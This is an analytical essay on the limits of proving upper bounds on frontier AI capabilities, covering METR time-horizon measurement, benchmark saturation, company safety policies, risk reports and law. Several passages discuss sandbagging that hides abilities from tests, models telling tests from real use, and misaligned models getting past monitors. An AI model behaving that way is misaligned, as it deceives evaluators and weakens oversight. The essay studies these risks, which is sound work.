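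The tasks should be harmless and easy enough that about 40% of people succeed without AI. Ruling out a doubling would then take around 50 people per group instead of 460. The organisers would also need some harder tasks, to check that AI has a similar effect on them. Half of each AI group should work with someone skilled at using the models, because the bound has to cover capable users as well as beginners.

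For AI research, a trial would compare a new model with an older one, since few researchers would agree to work without AI. A company could randomly assign one of the two to each of its smaller projects for three months and have experts judge the results without knowing which model each team used. The trial would measure only how much more the newer model helps, but that is what a developer needs to know when deciding whether its last bound still applies.

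## Can tests keep pace with the models?

A developer can set an upper bound only with a test that its models still partly fail. If version 4 of the crossword model solves all 50 of the organisers' puzzles, they learn that it can solve puzzles of that kind, but not where its ability ends. They would need harder puzzles, and version 5 might solve those too. Researchers call a test saturated once models score so high that it no longer shows their limits. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Neither score can establish a useful upper bound. The dispute is about whether people can write new tests as fast as models saturate the old ones, and the best evidence comes from METR's time horizons.

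### How METR measures a time horizon

As in *Think Fast*, a 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time, but METR lets models write out their reasoning and use tools. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's version of the measure. They collected 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One takes three seconds (which of four files is a shell script?), another takes nine minutes (fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation), and the longest takes 30 hours. The method has five steps:

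1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock. METR collected more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 21 tasks without human times, researchers estimated the length.
2. Each model attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt.
3. The researchers fit the same kind of logistic curve as in *Think Fast* to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length *t*: P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*), where *β* is the slope.
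4. They read off *h*, the length at which the curve crosses 50%.
5. They repeatedly redraw the task families, tasks and attempts at random and refit the curve to get a confidence interval.

By this method, the horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days.

A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks about as long as its 50% horizon. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 solved about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would therefore help a user less than if every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success. But METR now makes only six attempts at each task, and a model that fails all six could still have a true success rate as high as 39% on that task.

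### From even odds to rare successes

The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. At 80%, (*t*/*h*)^*β* must equal 1/4, so

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of 12 hours at 50% success and only a little over one hour at 80%. With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon would have been 3 hours, but the model's slope was shallower. A slope of 0.6 would give 1.2 hours.

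| Success rate | Task length with a slope of 1 | Task length with a slope of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 20% | 48 hours | about 120 hours |
| 5% | 228 hours | about 1,600 hours |

The top row matters for a user who wants to delegate work, but a developer who has to rule out a capability needs the bottom row, where the estimates from the two slopes differ by a factor of seven. METR's tasks at the time went up to 30 hours, so the last two rows depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

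Mistakes on easy tasks also affect the 50% horizon through the slope of the fitted curve. METR (2026) recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. This hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one, but its 50% horizon was 9 hours instead of 12. Without those failures, the curve could fall more steeply, which nearly doubled the 80% horizon and shortened the 50% one.

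### How saturation removes the upper limit

In January 2026, METR published *Time Horizon 1.1*, which increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, this reduced the upper limit of the interval from 4.4 times the estimated time horizon to 2.3 times, or about 12 hours for an estimate of 5.3 hours.

The improvement lasted three weeks, until METR added Opus 4.6 on 20 February. The upper limit for the new model was about 60 hours, five times the estimate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In its progress report that month, METR called even the expanded set of tasks nearly saturated.

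The interval widens because only failures on long tasks show where a model's ability ends. METR had 19 tasks that it estimated would take more than eight hours. According to Cotra, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and never solved the other five. If METR redraws 19 tasks at random from this group, allowing repeats, there is a 2.4% chance that it draws a failed task at most once. With so few failures, the fitted horizon can become very long. The highest 2.5% of draws determine the upper end of a 95% interval, so that limit depends on a handful of tasks. METR's actual procedure also redraws whole families of similar tasks, which makes the result even less stable.

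In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts its estimates. METR put the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. That estimate is only a lower bound, so it can't show that the model is below a threshold.

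### The November 2026 update

METR published results from a new set of tasks on 20 November. Kinniment and colleagues describe the relevant abilities in their title as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the update added more open-ended tasks and others that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

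That is almost twice as fast as the trend Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025, and amounts to a tenfold increase each year. At this pace, a fivefold gap between estimate and upper limit, like the one for Opus 4.6, represents more than eight months of progress, so METR's tests could barely distinguish Opus 4.6 from a model eight months ahead of it.

Suppose a model's time horizon is estimated at one working week, or about 40 hours. If the interval around that estimate is proportionally as narrow as the one METR achieved for Opus 4.5, its upper limit is 92 hours. If it is as wide as the one for Opus 4.6, the upper limit is 200 hours, or five working weeks. An upper bound on capability has to use the upper limit, so the new tasks help a developer only to the extent that the best models fail many of the longest ones.

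Models still do badly on METR's judgement tasks, so these tasks are far from saturated, but experts have to mark them by hand. The time horizon also covers a narrow range of work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the method to mathematical programming puzzles and concludes that a horizon summarises results on one benchmark and depends on which people provide the human times. A time horizon of one working week in software therefore doesn't bound what the same model can do in biology.

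### What the re-analyses change

Several statisticians and researchers reworked METR's data in 2026. They agree on the trend more than on the horizon of any one model.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), Nguyen and Fithian questioned the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They used the results of 26 models on 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task is for AI. Difficulty hardly changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises again. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted held-out results better than METR's.

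Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship between time and difficulty could become flat again for tasks longer than 30 hours, though they do not challenge the exponential growth. If difficulty barely changed between 40 and 400 hours, one modest improvement could take a model from 40-hour tasks to 400-hour tasks. A developer that had set a threshold at 160 hours and expected two more doublings before reaching it would get almost no warning.

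Zhao's November re-analysis, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), bears on how far the curve can be extended. In 2025, Toby Ord observed that METR's data fit well with a model having a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human. Under this rule, a model with a 12-hour horizon would complete a 120-hour task about 0.1% of the time, compared with about 9% under METR's logistic curve with a slope of 1. Later analyses, including one by Ord, concluded that the chance of failure declines as a task goes on.

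Zhao proved that the curve can't establish that the chance of failure declines within a task. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and mixing easy and hard ones can make the chance of failure seem to decline even if it is constant or rises within every task. This is possible whenever the slope is 1 or less, which means that the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was about a tenth of the 50% horizon. Repeated attempts at the same task provide some of the missing information by showing how much of the failure comes from particular tasks being hard. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of METR's sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, while the standard model predicts about 60%.

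Zhao also checked whether the start of a long task is as easy as a short task. In four experiments on two open models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Extrapolating from short tasks would then overestimate success on long ones, which is the safer error for an upper bound. But the experiments used an artificial task, and nobody has shown the same effect on METR's tasks.

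The human times are another source of error. METR found that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. For the longest tasks, METR relied mostly on guesses, since people had completed only 5 of the 31 under timed conditions. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, estimated how this uncertainty affects the horizons in late November. The table combines the results with METR's own checks from March.

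| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Other reasonable curve shapes | up to 35% lower for recent models | METR |
| Correcting for random error in task lengths | about 30% lower for the best models, possibly 0% to 60% | METR |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, little change for most models | METR |
| Counting people's failed attempts | 28% to 47% higher | ErnestScribbler |
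| A systematic error in human times | up to 2.3 times higher or lower | ErnestScribbler |

METR leaves out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. That is sensible for a best estimate, but a cautious upper bound should give more weight to changes that lengthen the horizon, since overestimating the horizon only makes the bound looser than necessary. Multiplying Opus 4.6's upper limit of 60 hours by 2.3 gives 138 hours, a crude but defensible limit for a model with an estimated horizon of 12 hours.

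The doubling time is much more stable. It changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations, because an error that affects every model equally does not change the trend. This may not hold if METR gave harder tasks to stronger workers, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data. Time horizons are therefore better for forecasting roughly when models will reach a threshold than for showing that a particular model is still below it.

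### The cost of harder tests

Lawrence Chan, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argued in early 2026 that developers are running out of benchmarks that can set upper bounds on AI capabilities. A year earlier, they could still point to hard tests that their models mostly failed. Then Opus 4.6 saturated the tests Anthropic had used to rule out the next level of danger, and the company relied on a survey of its own staff instead. Chan predicts that by mid-2027, if progress continues at the same rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous abilities in the best models.

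People can always write harder tests, but Chan points out that the tests get more expensive as models improve. Suppose METR wanted 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, with two people timed on each task. The timing alone would take 50 × 32 × 2 = 3,200 hours of specialist work, compared with 2,529 hours for all the human attempts in METR's original study, and could easily cost more than $1 million.

The real figure would probably be higher, because people often fail. In the original study, only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. At that rate, METR would need about 6,200 hours to get two successes per task, assuming failed attempts take as long as successful ones. If the horizon grows tenfold in a year, each task in a comparable set would have to be ten times as long. Even without failures, timing people on those tasks would take 32,000 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work.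 Each person would spend eight weeks on a task, and models would keep improving in the meantime.

METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate each model, partly because people have to check whether the model cheated. In May 2026, it had not published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3.

The new tasks from November help METR, but perhaps not much. If the best models have a horizon of 40 hours and it doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach about 160 hours, or one working month, by mid-2027. Chan's forecast will be wrong, at least for this kind of ability, if the new set contains many tasks longer than a working month that models still fail. Forecasts of this sort have tended to underestimate the pace of progress. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a 24-hour horizon. By early March, Cotra considered that much too low and guessed that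 the horizon would exceed 100 hours.

Cotra also doubts that time horizons will keep their meaning for tasks that take weeks. People can't usefully divide a one-hour debugging job, but they routinely split a year's work among a team. If most long projects are really collections of shorter ones, an agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any length by giving the parts to copies of itself, and there would be no limit for longer tests to reveal. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months. A colleague at METR suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need.

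Chan considered several alternatives to benchmarks. Uplift studies are too slow for decisions about the latest models. Outside forecasters may know too little about the technology, and the public may distrust a developer's survey of its own employees. Independent assessors with access to confidential information could publish summaries, but this arrangement is new and depends on people trusting the assessors. It can require a lot of trust, as when Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's assessment at the company.

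One reply to Chan proposed testing models on unsolved mathematical problems. Such problems cost nothing to time, and a model can't have seen the answers. But each can be used only once, since later models may learn the published solution, and nobody knows in advance how hard it is. A model's failure to solve a problem is weak evidence of a limit on its capabilities if the problem might be impossible. Another suggestion was to test models on work that somebody needs done anyway, which would spread the cost but make the results harder to compare.

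Chan's cost argument applies mainly to tests that place models on a human scale. A developer that wants to know whether a model can break into a particular kind of network can test it on a realistic one. If the model fails to break in, the developer doesn't need to know how long a person would take. A computer can rerun the test for each new model. But without a human scale, the developer can't say how far below the threshold a model is, and so how soon models might reach it. These tests are also as open to saturation as any others.

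Chan's deeper objection applies to every method. People look for upper bounds on the assumption that models are still too weak to be dangerous. If that stops being true, better tests will not produce a reassuring result, because an accurate test will show that the models are dangerous.

### Wrong bounds and outdated ones

ARC-AGI-3, which tests models in unfamiliar interactive environments, shows how short-lived a limit can be. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reports that at launch people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), Mowshowitz quotes the foundation's results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. OpenAI had already reported 99.9% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra and called the benchmark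 saturated.

These results come from newer models, so they don't show that the March limit was wrong. It became outdated when OpenAI and others replaced the models it covered.

By contrast, a bound of 70.3% on what GPT-6.2 Astra could score under any setup would have been wrong, because the same model scored 100% when someone changed the software around it. The March limit might be wrong for the same reason. Researchers could check by giving the March models the best setups developed since. The limit was right if the models still score about 1%, but if one of them reaches 20%, testers had missed most of its ability.

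When a bound becomes outdated, a developer has to test its new models, but it can still rely on the old bound for the old model. When a bound is wrong, the developer also has reason to doubt the other bounds it set by the same method, including those for models already released. It needs better elicitation or a wider margin, because running the same kind of test more often won't help.

METR's switch to a new set of tasks in January 2026 provides a small check on the upper limits it had calculated with the old set. *Time Horizon 1.1* lists old and new estimates for seven models. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, but none of the seven new estimates exceeded the old upper limit for that model. The test was easy to pass, because about two-thirds of the new set came from the old one and METR did not try to elicit much more from the models.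 METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. Outside testers can no longer find out whether the limits for the withdrawn models were right.

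## What should be decided when a bound holds, and when it cannot be shown?

A developer that can't establish a model's limits still has to decide which safeguards to apply. Take a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons. Let *q* be the chance that the model has the dangerous ability, *L* the expected loss that the filter would prevent if it does, and *C* the cost of the filter. The filter is worth its cost when

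*q* × *L* > *C*

Suppose the filter costs $100 million and *L* is $10 billion. *C* is then 1% of *L*, so the filter is worthwhile whenever *q* is above 1%. If the developer can show only that *q* is at most 5%, the filter could prevent up to $500 million in expected losses, and a cautious developer will use it. If better evidence lowers the upper bound on *q* to 0.5%, the filter can prevent at most $50 million, and the developer can leave it out.

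Whether a test can lower *q* that far depends on how often it misses the ability. Suppose *q* starts at 5% and the model fails a test that no model without the ability could pass. If a model with the ability would fail 10% of the time, because of poor elicitation or sandbagging, *q* falls to about 0.5%. If it would fail 20% of the time, *q* falls only to 1.04%, and the developer should keep the filter. With the better test, the developer can usually do without the filter, which saves about $45 million on average, far more than the few million dollars that harder tasks would cost.

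An unnecessary filter costs the developer money and frustrates users whose harmless questions it blocks, while a missing filter mostly hurts people who had no say in the decision. If the developer would bear only a tenth of the loss, through lawsuits and lost business, its break-even point is 10% instead of 1%. At *q* = 5%, it would save money by leaving out a filter that everyone else would want. This is the main economic reason for not leaving developers to decide alone how much proof is enough.

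### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy required stronger safeguards if a model had reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below one. The policy therefore required the same response to an unproven bound as to a failed one. Anthropic had ruled out the need for these safeguards for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but it applied them to Opus 4 without having determined whether the model required them.

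The safeguards included classifiers, separate models that read prompts and answers and block a narrow class of material about weapons. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One of them limits how fast data can leave the company's servers. The weights are a very large file, so copying them at that speed would take long enough to give staff a chance to notice.

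This caution had fairly small downsides. The classifiers needed a moderate amount of extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions, and Anthropic could remove the protections if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold. But the company still had to establish an upper bound to show that the model did not need the next, stricter level of safeguards.

In February 2026, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" about biological risk. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it had supported did not settle the question, because those results were ambiguous too.

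OpenAI made similar precautionary decisions. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer, as having "High" capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It did the same for GPT-5 the next month, and for GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity in February 2026. When it released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, however, it relied on its conclusion that the model was below High. Precaution would have been much more restrictive there, because OpenAI would have had to withhold the weights, since nobody can keep a filter on a model that other people run and modify.

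### A survey of sixteen people

Anthropic found it harder to set an upper bound on its models' ability to do AI research. The threshold in early 2026 was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks of the model pursuing harmful goals and explained how the company had reduced them. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

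According to the model's system card, as quoted in The Memo's *Special edition* (2026), Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests, so they "no longer provide useful evidence" for ruling out the next level. METR found that the company's conclusion was based mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. One question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its scaffolding or tools. Estimates of how much the model raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

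A survey this small is weak evidence even of what the company's staff believe. If all 16 people had given the same answer, and they were a random sample of Anthropic's researchers, up to 17% of their colleagues could still disagree, at 95% confidence. Asking more people would reduce that figure, but it wouldn't correct an error they all shared. For example, they might all underestimate the model because nobody at the company has yet built the scaffold that would let it do the job.

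In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic could release the model with its existing safeguards, but thought that the system for making such decisions had "broken down" and that every other company's system was worse. Another weakness of the tests was that Opus 4.6 could often distinguish them from real use, even when its output didn't mention this. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that this was not yet distorting the results much.

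Besides using the survey, Anthropic published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 in February. It had promised, when it released Claude Opus 4.5, to write one for every later model that was clearly more capable. Anthropic therefore did much of what crossing the threshold would have required. METR reviewed an unredacted version of the report, and Anthropic sent METR a revised one in March. Writing such a report is much less burdensome than delaying a release, so it can be worthwhile even if the model is unlikely to have crossed the threshold.

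### From thresholds to risk reports

Two weeks after publishing the sabotage report, Anthropic replaced its policy. It had already loosened the link between test scores and safeguards. The original 2023 policy required a buffer large enough that a model would stay below a threshold even if its effective training compute increased sixfold. Anthropic dropped this requirement in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. In a review of the policy's first year, the company also found that some of its tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting.

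The 2026 rewrite went further. Anthropic cited the zone of ambiguity, governments' slowness to act, and its own inability to meet some of the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

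Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also requires a risk report every three to six months that describes the models' abilities and Anthropic's safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. Uncertainty about a bound used to trigger a particular safeguard automatically, and is now one consideration in an overall judgement.

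Anthropic developed the format from a May 2025 report on its safeguards. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), published later that year as practice for possible future obligations under the company's policy, concluded that the risk of misaligned models contributing substantially to a catastrophe was very low but "not fully negligible". By summer 2026, the evidence was less clear. In June, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, and METR could not use the tasks to set an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, choose poor measures of success.

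In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was below the research threshold, partly by comparing it with Mythos 5. Such a comparison is quick, but it carries over any mistake about the earlier model. If Mythos 5 can do more than its testers realised, Opus 5 may be able to as well.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to cause harm without anyone noticing. Others are that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several milder kinds of misalignment. Anthropic calls successful mitigation of undetected pervasive misalignment only "somewhat likely", so in that case its argument depends more on the other claims. The limitations Anthropic lists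 include the possibility that the models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had saturated.

METR followed in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version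 also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. The reviewers' agreement that risk is low is therefore weaker support than it sounds. It depends on the models' abilities being limited, but Anthropic is working to extend those abilities, and METR could not set an upper bound on Mythos 5's abilities with its June tasks.

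METR also evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In the summary published in November, METR called the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks a program can check. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain about this. METR drafted the summary and approved the final version, but Anthropic had a chance to edit it in between.

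### What the companies' policies require

The leading companies set thresholds for similar abilities but define them differently. The table gives examples from Anthropic's July 2026 policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, and the September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Company | Weapons | AI research | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds, or a substitute for scarce experts in designing new weapons | Replacing all research staff at up to five times the cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress | The company's planned safeguards, with a stricter standard recommended for the industry |
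| OpenAI | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that lets novices create known biological or chemical threats | An effect like giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Sufficient safeguards before release, and also during development at the "Critical" level |
| Google | Help that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Substantially faster AI progress, or full automation of any AI research team at similar cost | A safety case before general release |

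Most of these definitions describe effects in the world, so a test score alone can't show whether a model is below the threshold. The effects can also be hard to define precisely. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that its research threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools merely kept overall progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Two companies could therefore get the same benefit from AI and reach different conclusions, depending on whether progress from other sources was speeding up or slowing down.

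Anthropic also has a threshold for misaligned models in high-stakes settings. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have both extensive access to sensitive assets and a "moderate capacity" for autonomous action and subterfuge. At first, a developer's safety argument may "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the policy calls for a combination of evidence, such as restrictions on access, monitoring, and tests of whether models tend to deceive people. Judging by METR's October review, Anthropic's argument still depended mostly on its models' limited capabilities.

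### What the law requires

The most detailed legal standard for upper bounds is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter, which covers the most advanced models, requires signatories to "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" with state-of-the-art methods. They may have to fine-tune the model or adjust its computing budget, tools, scaffolding and prompts.

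The code also requires signatories to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for under-elicitation and for capability improvements after the test. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must take further measures before proceeding. The code doesn't give a number for the margin, so a company and a regulator could still disagree about whether 10 points on a test are enough.

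California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires transparency more than proof. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they approach "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and must summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, such as not following its own framework. But the law doesn't define what level of ability is too dangerous or how strong the evidence has to be. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach.

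Federal policy is less settled. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But in June, the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Developers can't easily prepare evidence for this system because they don't know what level of proof would satisfy the government.

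Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that Congress had three major proposals before it in early December. All three would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, so a developer that couldn't justify a release would have to wait. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

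The effect of an inconclusive test depends on how such a power is designed. It delays the release if the developer needs approval, but lets the release go ahead if the government first has to prove that the model is dangerous. One objection to a draft bill by Anthropic that leaked in autumn 2026 concerned this burden of proof. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), thought the bill set an "enormously high bar" for the government to block a company's systems. Mowshowitz doubted that the bill was clearly better than no bill, given how much state law it would have overridden.

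### Treating an unproven bound as a failed one

People who want inconclusive evidence to count against a model point out that the developer controls the tests and profits from the release, while the public bears most of the harm if the bound is wrong. This rule also gives the developer a reason to pay for better tests. Barnett and Thiergart would go further and halt development when nobody can justify the assumptions behind a reassuring result. Calvin criticised Anthropic's 2026 policy for abandoning "unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company can't provide enough assurance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

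A strict default may soon stop everything, because once the best models saturate the tests, no developer can prove a bound, even if its model is not dangerous. Anthropic argues that if careful companies then paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". A safeguard also prevents less harm if attackers can switch to a competitor's model. If 80% of the harm would happen anyway, the break-even point for the $100 million filter in the decision model rises from 1% to 5%.

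Every company can make this argument about the others, and if they all do, none will use a filter that they would all accept as a common rule. Rules that bind every developer avoid this problem, which is part of the appeal of a shared limit on pretraining loss. Anthropic's policy partly addresses the problem by requiring the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve the risk report if a decision to proceed depends largely on what competitors are doing.

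Anthropic also promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model, can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. This promise requires an upper bound on other companies' abilities, including those of their unreleased models. That bound is harder to establish than one on Anthropic's own models, so the promise may rarely apply even when Anthropic is ahead.

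*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. But it warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and notes that the new risk reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

The right default also depends on what the safeguard costs. Suppose a six-month halt would cost $3 billion and prevent the same $10 billion loss as the filter. The halt would be worthwhile only if *q* were above 30%, so an upper bound of 5% would justify the filter but not the halt. If the possible loss were $1 trillion, the break-even point for the halt would be 0.3%, and a 5% bound would be far too high to rule out the halt. People who agree on the test results can therefore disagree about a halt if they differ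 on how bad the worst outcome would be or how much of it a halt would prevent.

### Accepting expert judgement

Experts can use evidence that no benchmark captures. METR's staff, for instance, could learn from how Mythos 5 failed as well as from how often it did. Experts can also reach a conclusion in weeks, before the developer has replaced the model. A strict rule that ignored such evidence would treat a model that people have good reason to think harmless the same as one they know nothing about.

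But it is hard to check whether experts' estimates are accurate enough. Suppose a panel gives each new model a 0.5% chance of having a dangerous ability. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 0.5% of such models have the ability, someone would need to follow about 600 without finding it. There aren't that many frontier models, and they aren't independent of one another. Anyone judging the panel's reliability therefore has to look at its less extreme predictions, such as whether the next model will pass a certain test.

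The experts who know a model best often work for its developer and may own shares in it. METR's experiment with programmers showed that people can be wrong about how much AI helps them even after months of using it. Outside reviewers have fewer conflicts of interest but depend on the company for access. Anthropic now requires that its formal reviewers have no financial interest in the company, and lets them publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information. This review is mandatory only if a model has crossed the research threshold and Anthropic has removed information that readers would need to judge the public report. If Anthropic wrongly concluded that a model was below the threshold, it would therefore not have to let outsiders check that conclusion.

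### Resting the case on safeguards

A developer can avoid some of these problems by assuming that the model has the dangerous ability and showing that its safeguards are good enough. This argument still works after the tests have saturated. Testers can attack a filter directly, and the developer can fix the weaknesses they find. In the exchange with Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had seen worrying results in trials of how much its models help with biology, and had blocked potential attempts to misuse them for bioweapons.

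Safeguards have to be very good to replace a strong bound. Suppose misuse of an unfiltered model with the ability would cause an expected loss of $10 billion. If the model certainly has the ability and a filter prevents 90% of the harm, the remaining expected loss is $1 billion, twice that of an unfiltered model with a 5% chance of having the ability. To match an unfiltered model with a 0.5% chance, the filter would have to prevent 99.5% of the harm.

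Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. The August commentary reports that Anthropic overlooked a gap in its classifiers for eleven months and revised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as a result. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* also lists an incident in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. A developer that relies on safeguards needs to test them in use and check that they are switched on.

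Combining a bound with safeguards can make up for weaknesses in both. If there is a 5% chance that a model has the ability and a filter lets through 10% of the harm, the remaining expected loss is $50 million, the same as with an upper bound of 0.5% on that chance and no filter. This works for misuse because the filter's quality has little to do with whether the model knows biology. It works less well for a misaligned model, since the abilities that would let it cause harm may also help it get past its monitors. A developer that has underestimated the model would then be wrong about both the bound and the safeguards.
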